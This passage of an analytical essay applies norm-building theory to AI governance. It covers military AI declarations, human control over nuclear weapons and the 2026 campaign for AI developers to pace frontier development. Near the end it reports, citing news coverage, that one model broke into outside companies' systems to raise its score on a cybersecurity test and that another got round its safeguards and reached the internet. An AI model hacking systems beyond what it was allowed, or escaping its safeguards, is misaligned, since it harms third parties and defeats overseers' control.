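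That criticism does not apply to Finnemore and Hollis, whose norm entrepreneurs include Transparency International and the landmine campaigners. But the landmine campaigners succeeded by persuading governments to bind themselves. Activists may share the expectation of "nothing about us without us" while the companies that collect data do not. If a norm is an expectation within a group, it would then be a norm among activists but still only a proposal to the companies.

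Activists who bring in governments may lose control of the result. An alliance of 180 non-governmental organisations pushed for the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, but states shut it out of the final negotiations and took over the agenda. Finnemore and Hollis cite this as a prominent case of norm capture.

### Cyber diplomacy as a blueprint

The Paris Peace Forum published the report by Rice and Lindsey Curtet as the Paris Call community's contribution to the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. The report drew on five workshops and a survey of 50 people, mostly from Europe and North America. Microsoft and several security firms contributed, and some of these companies also fund the Forum. The contributing companies know the threats well, but they have a stake in which rules governments choose.

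Rice and Lindsey Curtet say the successes of cyber diplomacy include the agreement that international law applies online, and practical groups such as the International Counter Ransomware Initiative, whose 68 members help one another during attacks. They say its failures include years of negotiation that produced voluntary norms with no means of enforcement. They also conclude that governments discuss the use and security of a technology more readily than ethical limits on innovation, and they frame their own report accordingly, concentrating on people who use AI to do harm, especially in cyberattacks.

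Rice and Lindsey Curtet propose a five-step test for each such risk. Policymakers ask whether the risk falls within the scope of an existing cybersecurity framework, and whether that framework deals with it adequately. They then identify any gaps and consider whether extra measures could fill them. Finally, they compare the costs of adapting the old framework and building a new one, and choose between them. Rice and Lindsey Curtet expect that adaptation will often be enough, so negotiators can save their effort for severe risks that existing norms cannot cover. They suggest that the test could later be used for chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

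The test amounts to a procedure for deciding when to graft a norm onto an existing institution. Its five steps address only coverage and cost, not who belongs to the host institution or what its members care about, so the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software might have passed easily.

### Does the argument about cyberspace hold for AI?

Writers who apply the account to AI assume that lessons about norms carry over from one field to another. Finnemore and Hollis had to defend the same assumption for cyberspace, which many people thought too unusual for ordinary norm-building. They responded by pointing to other fields that share the features said to make cyberspace unique. Some of their answers work better for AI than others.

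One worry is that engineers can change a technology faster than people can revise their shared expectations. Finnemore and Hollis concede that the pace of digital change may be unmatched, but they compare it with epidemics. Ebola spread exponentially and influenza mutates rapidly, yet health officials promote norms and use the urgency of an outbreak to win acceptance for them. This shows that officials think norms are worth trying, but it doesn't show that norms keep up with the threat. The comparison also works best where the desired conduct stays the same while the threat changes, as with handwashing. By that reasoning, a norm requiring developers to report serious incidents could last through many generations of models, while a norm that refers to a particular capability could soon be obsolete.

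In February 2025 the experts in Rice and Lindsey Curtet's report judged that AI was unlikely to change the basic nature of cyber risks in the short term, and they discussed autonomous agents as a disruptive trend to prepare for. Agents that carry out long tasks by themselves are now in ordinary use, so a norm based on that judgement would already need review. Unlike the spread of a virus, however, the pace of AI development is set partly by AI companies, which could in principle accept a norm about it.

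On scale, Finnemore and Hollis point to carbon emissions, which are at least as pervasive as digital technology. People have still made slow but real progress in building norms about them. A norm for everyone who uses AI would face similar difficulties. Promoters of a norm for the companies that train the most capable models would have to persuade only a handful of organisations, which makes this part of the AI problem easier than most of cybersecurity. Finnemore and Hollis say that shaming works best in small, closely connected groups, above all in families. In a large and varied group, someone who breaks a norm may decide that membership is not worth having and leave.

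The leading AI companies recruit from one another, and their researchers read one another's work, so a company with a bad reputation among its peers could lose staff. But close ties reinforce whatever norm a group already has, and these rivals may all expect one another to move as fast as possible. The group is also hard to keep small, and someone who downloads a model has no standing among the leading developers to lose. Sweijs and Romansky note that people can share models and algorithms online fairly easily, and that trained systems can run on older chips.

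Finnemore and Hollis's argument transfers least well to AI where it deals with secrecy. They argue that governments used proxies and false-flag attacks long before the internet, and that anonymity makes enforcing norms harder more than it hinders creating them, because nearly everyone already condemns a sneak attack. This holds for criminal misuse of AI, which may be easier to trace than ordinary hacking when it runs through a company's own servers. Rice and Lindsey Curtet report that developers have attributed some misuse to specific hackers, sometimes before any harm occurred. Developers cannot monitor open models in the same way when people run them on their own machines.

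Secrecy about what AI developers do in private hinders the creation of norms as well as their enforcement. Companies use models internally before releasing them, and outsiders have little means of knowing what those models can do or how the companies use them. Finnemore and Hollis write of secret agreements that "Actors cannot internalize norms they cannot know", and people can hardly form expectations about conduct they have never heard of. There is also no established view of what would be wrong, as there is with a sneak attack. For example, it is unsettled whether a company should notify anyone before it uses a powerful unreleased model in its own research.

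The Paris Peace Forum has since launched a network called INTAiC to collect evidence of AI misuse across borders. According to the Forum's *Policy Initiatives*, the people who secure AI systems and those who defend networks have long worked separately, with different concepts and terms. The Forum told a United Nations event that no single country or organisation could close the evidence gap. Shared evidence of misuse would help, but it would not by itself show how developers use their unreleased models.

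Finnemore and Hollis did not see private ownership as an obstacle to cyber norms, because states already regulate privately owned resources in industries such as shipping and mining. They add that cables and servers sit on some state's territory, where governments can regulate them. The same is true of data centres, and Sweijs and Romansky observe that only a few firms make the most advanced chips. States therefore have the power to regulate the training of large models, but they depend heavily on the companies they would be regulating. Armed forces struggle to match the private sector's money and talent, and Rice and Lindsey Curtet think developers are probably indispensable for identifying who misuses their models. Private ownership does not prevent norms for AI, but it lets developers decide which facts the negotiators receive.

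Finnemore and Hollis argue that programmers write code under professional norms about what makes it good, and can write it to help governments as easily as to evade them. They are answering early internet enthusiasts, who believed that code governed cyberspace and left little room for other rules. AI developers also have professional norms, which influence how they train and test a model. But developers do not write its behaviour line by line, and it may do things that they neither intended nor foresaw. Rice and Lindsey Curtet warn that the link between what a deployer intended and what happens weakens as agents interact. A norm can still require people to test, monitor and stop their systems, but it gives less assurance about how those systems will behave than a norm of good programming gives about ordinary software.

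The last feature is **shared governance**, in which companies, engineers and civil society groups help states run the internet. Many technologists are attached to this arrangement and distrust regulation from above. Finnemore and Hollis reply that vaccine programmes and securities regulation use similar arrangements, and that participants say inclusion helps norms spread because people comply more readily with rules they helped to write. AI has many forums but no counterpart to the body that manages internet names and addresses. Gasser's *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field* describes a system with many decision-making centres and no final authority. Promoters of AI norms therefore meet less resistance from an established order but also have less to graft new norms onto.

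Participation is also uneven. Rice and Lindsey Curtet cite a UN advisory body's review of seven AI initiatives outside the UN, which found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. If a sense of ownership helps norms spread, this is an obstacle, because most countries have little reason to feel it. Gasser also warns that AI rules based on one society's laws and values work poorly in others, and cites the experience of copying Europe's data-protection law.

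### Norms that nobody promotes

The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss raise a more basic difficulty in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022). They argue that researchers pay too much attention to public debate and too little to what people do when they design, test and operate weapons. Their main example is air defence. Armed forces have used systems with automated functions for decades, because incoming missiles leave little time to think. The operators' part in the decision to fire gradually became smaller and more hurried, and this came to seem normal without any government proposing it as a norm. Diplomats are therefore debating how much control humans should keep over weapons after armed forces have already partly settled the question in practice.

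Finnemore and Hollis would accept much of this. They too count habit as a source of norms, citing the QWERTY keyboard, which survives because everyone is used to it, and they refer in a footnote to the growing research on practices. But they treat habit as less important than the work of entrepreneurs, whereas Bode and Huelss treat everyday practice as a main source of norms, even for something as serious as the use of force.

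The two accounts also differ in who can see the habit forming. People in a conference room can watch where Jane sits, and a government that dislikes a practice can challenge it, as the United States did when it indicted the Chinese officers. Much of the practice that Bode and Huelss describe happens in procurement offices, laboratories and control rooms, where outsiders can't easily see it. Finnemore and Hollis raise a similar problem when they discuss customary law. They write that if the most skilled actors hide what they do, custom may form around the conduct of the less skilled. They imagine an encryption norm that settles on a level too weak to protect anyone because those able to break it keep quiet. The equivalent in AI would be a standard of safe practice based only on the models and weapons that outsiders have seen.

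A practice is not always a norm, however. An army may automate a decision for speed and convenience while its officers still think a human ought to make it. Finnemore and Sikkink's test of how actors justify themselves helps to distinguish the two. The expectation of human control survives if an army feels obliged to explain why an operator had only seconds to approve a strike. If nobody asks for an explanation and the army offers none, Bode and Huelss are probably right that the norm has changed.

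## Three attempts to build norms for AI

Finnemore and Hollis did not write about the three cases below, so applying their account to them is a new interpretation, except where a named source makes the same point. The same questions apply to each case: who promotes the norm, whom it binds, what it calls for and on what basis, which institution and tools its promoters use, and whether anyone has changed their conduct.

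### Responsible military AI

Governments that want limits on military AI have tried both new institutions and an old one, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Since 2014 its members have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wants a binding treaty, as do Austria and many other states. They base their case on the laws of war and on the moral claim that a machine should not decide to kill a person.

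The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to the convention, so a norm agreed there would apply to the armed forces that matter most. But its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. They later asked their expert group to work out the elements of a possible agreement by the convention's review conference in November 2026.

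A state can also support a ban but define the banned weapons so narrowly that the ban hardly applies. In 2018 China proposed calling an autonomous weapon unacceptable only if, among other things, it could not be switched off once launched and killed indiscriminately, traits few armies would want in a weapon.

Supporters of a treaty have therefore also gone to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a nonbinding resolution on autonomous weapons and three, including Russia, voted against. A year later the United States joined the opponents of a similar one, which still passed with more than 150 votes.

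The newer platforms have less demanding goals and a broader scope. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which bring in companies and academics as well as governments. The United States launched a Political Declaration at the first summit and issued a revised version that November. Both rely on political commitments. Under the declaration, which does not ban any weapon, armed forces should review AI weapons for legality, test them, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

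| Text | Date | Endorsing states | Major powers that stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | about 60 | Russia, India |
| Political Declaration, revised version | early November 2023 | about 30 | China, Russia, India |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul | September 2024 | 61 | China, Russia, India |
| Political Declaration | late November 2024 | 58 | China, Russia, India |
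| REAIM declaration, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 | United States, China, Russia, India |

The organisers did not invite Russia to the first REAIM summit, so its absence was not entirely its own choice. China endorsed the first summit's text but neither of the later ones. At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, 50 of the 85 countries attending declined to sign the text.

There is little evidence that any of this has changed how armies behave. A US defence department directive, updated a month before the declaration's launch, already required testing and senior review of autonomous weapons. For the United States, endorsement mostly meant inviting others to adopt its own practice. It is hard to name a weapon that any endorsing state has given up or redesigned as a result. Compliance is also hard to check, so the declaration does poorly on Sweijs and Romansky's condition of verifiability.

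Finnemore and Hollis's account explains the contrast between the forums fairly well. The consensus rule has shaped what the older forum can produce, while the new platforms gathered signatures quickly because their founders chose the procedure and kept the demands modest. The account also helps explain the fall from 61 endorsements to 35. If some governments had signed partly to stay on good terms with Washington, they had less reason to sign once Washington stayed away. But the texts differ, so the numbers don't cleanly measure support. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at UNIDIR, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing the more concrete policies in the 2026 text.

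Military competition explains the behaviour of the largest powers at least as well. At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries go ahead. A change of president also explains the American reversal more simply than the design of the summits does. Process seems to have had more influence on which small and middle-sized states signed, and how soon, than on the states with the most advanced weapons.

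### Human control of nuclear weapons

The first version of the American declaration, in February 2023, also said that humans should keep control of decisions about nuclear weapons. The United States took that sentence out of the revised version and pursued the subject separately.

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's account included the same point. Both leaders also said that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly. They did not sign an agreement, define human control or set up a procedure for checking it.

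The United States, Britain and France promoted the norm. In 2022 they promised to keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to make the same promise. The Seoul blueprint repeated the 2022 wording that September, and China did not endorse it. Two months later Xi accepted a shorter and narrower sentence in a private meeting with Biden. Finnemore and Hollis would recognise the advantage of a deal between two governments, which let China agree with the United States without joining a text that other states had written.

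The shorter sentence requires much less, because it covers the decision but not the information a leader bases it on. If software wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, a human would still make the decision. Bode and Huelss's work on air defence suggests that human control can become nominal without anyone proposing to give it up.

Congress restated part of the commitment soon afterwards, in December 2024, when it declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that a president's nuclear decisions require positive human action. China has continued to call for human control over weapons in general, which is a looser commitment. The two sides' accounts of Donald Trump's meeting with Xi in South Korea in October 2025 dealt mainly with trade. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic,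 welcomes White House steps in September 2026 towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could limit the damage from an accident, but it would not commit either country to human control over nuclear launches.

Other states have adopted the idea more readily than the wording. In late 2025 more than a hundred countries supported a General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. The United States and Russia were among those that voted against it. The states without nuclear weapons thus want a norm for the states that have them, while some nuclear-armed states prefer to make their own promises. Britain and France made their promises before the Lima meeting, so those promises are not evidence that the meeting started a cascade.

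Self-interest explains the Lima statement better than norm-building does. Hardly any leader would want to let a machine start a nuclear war, or let a general start one through a machine. In the 2015 espionage agreement, China agreed to give up something valuable, whereas in the Lima statement both leaders agreed to keep a power they already had. Finnemore and Hollis's account adds a reason to state this publicly, because each government can now cite the statement if the other automates too much, and so can officials who oppose automation at home. The statement's value will depend on whether anyone cites it, and nuclear command systems are secret enough that the occasion may never arise in public.

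### Pacing the frontier

The third norm would apply to the few companies that develop the most capable AI models. Its promoters want these companies to slow down when safety work falls behind. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development in case that became necessary. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

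Amodei then became the most prominent promoter. In an essay on 12 September he proposed that companies admit outside evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. His second essay, on 30 November, outlined a federal law. It would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the pace of AI development and the use of AI to build better AI without human guidance.

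He also announced steps Anthropic would take without a law. It had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files needed to copy it. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable. In Finnemore and Hollis's terms, the waiting period is a rule because it sets the conduct in advance, while "pace the frontier" is closer to a principle.

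"Pace" is a carefully chosen frame. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A company can therefore support pacing without agreeing to stop, and people who disagree about how much to slow down can sign the same statement. This makes the norm easier to accept, but it also makes it harder to apply, because the signers may not agree on what it requires.

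#### How one company is supposed to influence the rest

In Amodei's "Race to the Top" theory, Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and shows that it is workable, and rivals copy it because they compete for the same staff and customers. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down what attracted them to Anthropic, and writes that after a few have done so, other companies become much more interested in the practice. This combines two of the tools in the 2016 article. The threat of losing staff is an incentive, and it rests on a company's reputation, which depends on what researchers across the industry admire.

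Amodei admits that a leading company has the most influence but also speeds up the whole field by leading. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this undermines the strategy. He argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to build superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible, and he considers even its best practice woefully inadequate. He also suspects that applicants may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the rivals who hear about it. Even if he is right, a rival that acted on that praise would still have adopted the practice.

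#### What the other developers did

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's September essay on the day it appeared. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he wrote that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to set a safe pace for itself. He said that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe, adding, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would."

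OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each one. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Perplexity is also a loose fit for the purpose, because OpenAI says the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and a perplexity score does not show that.

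The closest thing to a joint commitment came from the White House. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility.

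The accord spread one part of Amodei's plan, the use of embedded evaluators, which he had already committed Anthropic to. But he had also asked governments to help set the pace of AI development, and Trump had rejected calls for regulation earlier that month. This looks like a mild form of norm capture, because the government adopted the language of safety and the demand for evaluators but left out the demand to slow down. The accord could also be a first step towards law, since its text mentions future "laws or regulations".

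#### The antitrust suit

A norm among competitors raises a legal problem that the landmine campaigners did not face. On 18 September four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. As evidence they cite the public replies to Amodei's essay and the July statement in which staff acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

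The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, though Altman said companies did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

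Whatever the court decides, the suit creates a problem for the norm's promoters. Public statements that each company expects the others to slow down are the best evidence that a norm exists, but the plaintiffs cite the same statements as evidence of a conspiracy. Companies therefore have a reason to limit themselves to separate announcements and appeals for legislation, which is roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI did on 30 November. This approach also gives each company the least assurance about its rivals.

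#### Critics of the messenger

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

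This is naming and shaming, with Anthropic's own statements as the standard. It also attacks Amodei's credibility as a promoter. Finnemore thought the landmine campaign benefited from messengers whom nobody suspected of an ulterior motive. Anthropic lacks that advantage because it sells the product it wants to slow down and, as a leading developer, might gain from rules that burden the developers behind it. But a company can demonstrate restraint by accepting the losses that restraint brings, which an advocacy group cannot do.

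Other critics accept the direction but think the steps are too small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States does not have that long a lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He favours pausing as soon as possible to seek one.

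#### Has restraint become a shared expectation?

By early December 2026, the leading developers had not agreed on a speed, a measure or what should trigger a delay. OpenAI responded to Anthropic's waiting period with a different scheme, and Meta rejected coordination altogether.

A weaker expectation may be forming that a developer will hold back a model when it finds a serious safety problem and will explain its decision publicly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each delayed something and cited safety. Zuckerberg's post is some evidence of this expectation by Finnemore and Sikkink's test of justification, because he felt he had to show that Meta had been careful. But he also used the delay to argue that collective restraint was unnecessary, which counts against the stronger norm.

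The account explains the form of the campaign well, including the choice of frame, the contest over what the norm means and the appeal to reputation in a small profession. It explains the delays less well. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused training in July after one of its models broke into outside companies' systems to improve its score on a cybersecurity test. This was weeks before Amodei's first essay. OpenAI paused again in September after another model got round its safeguards and reached the internet. A company that has just lost control of a model has reason enough to stop, whatever its rivals expect. OpenAI also had less to lose by pausing in September because it was short of computing power. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that the company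 had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

Competition explains why the companies ask for shared rules instead of slowing down on their own. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that without shared rules, cautious developers would fall behind. Anthropic's delay is the best evidence for the norm, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. But the delay was only six weeks, and the company could expect some benefit to its reputation less than two weeks after the statement against it. The evidence would be stronger if a second developer held back a model without having had a security failure, when a rival was about to overtake it.
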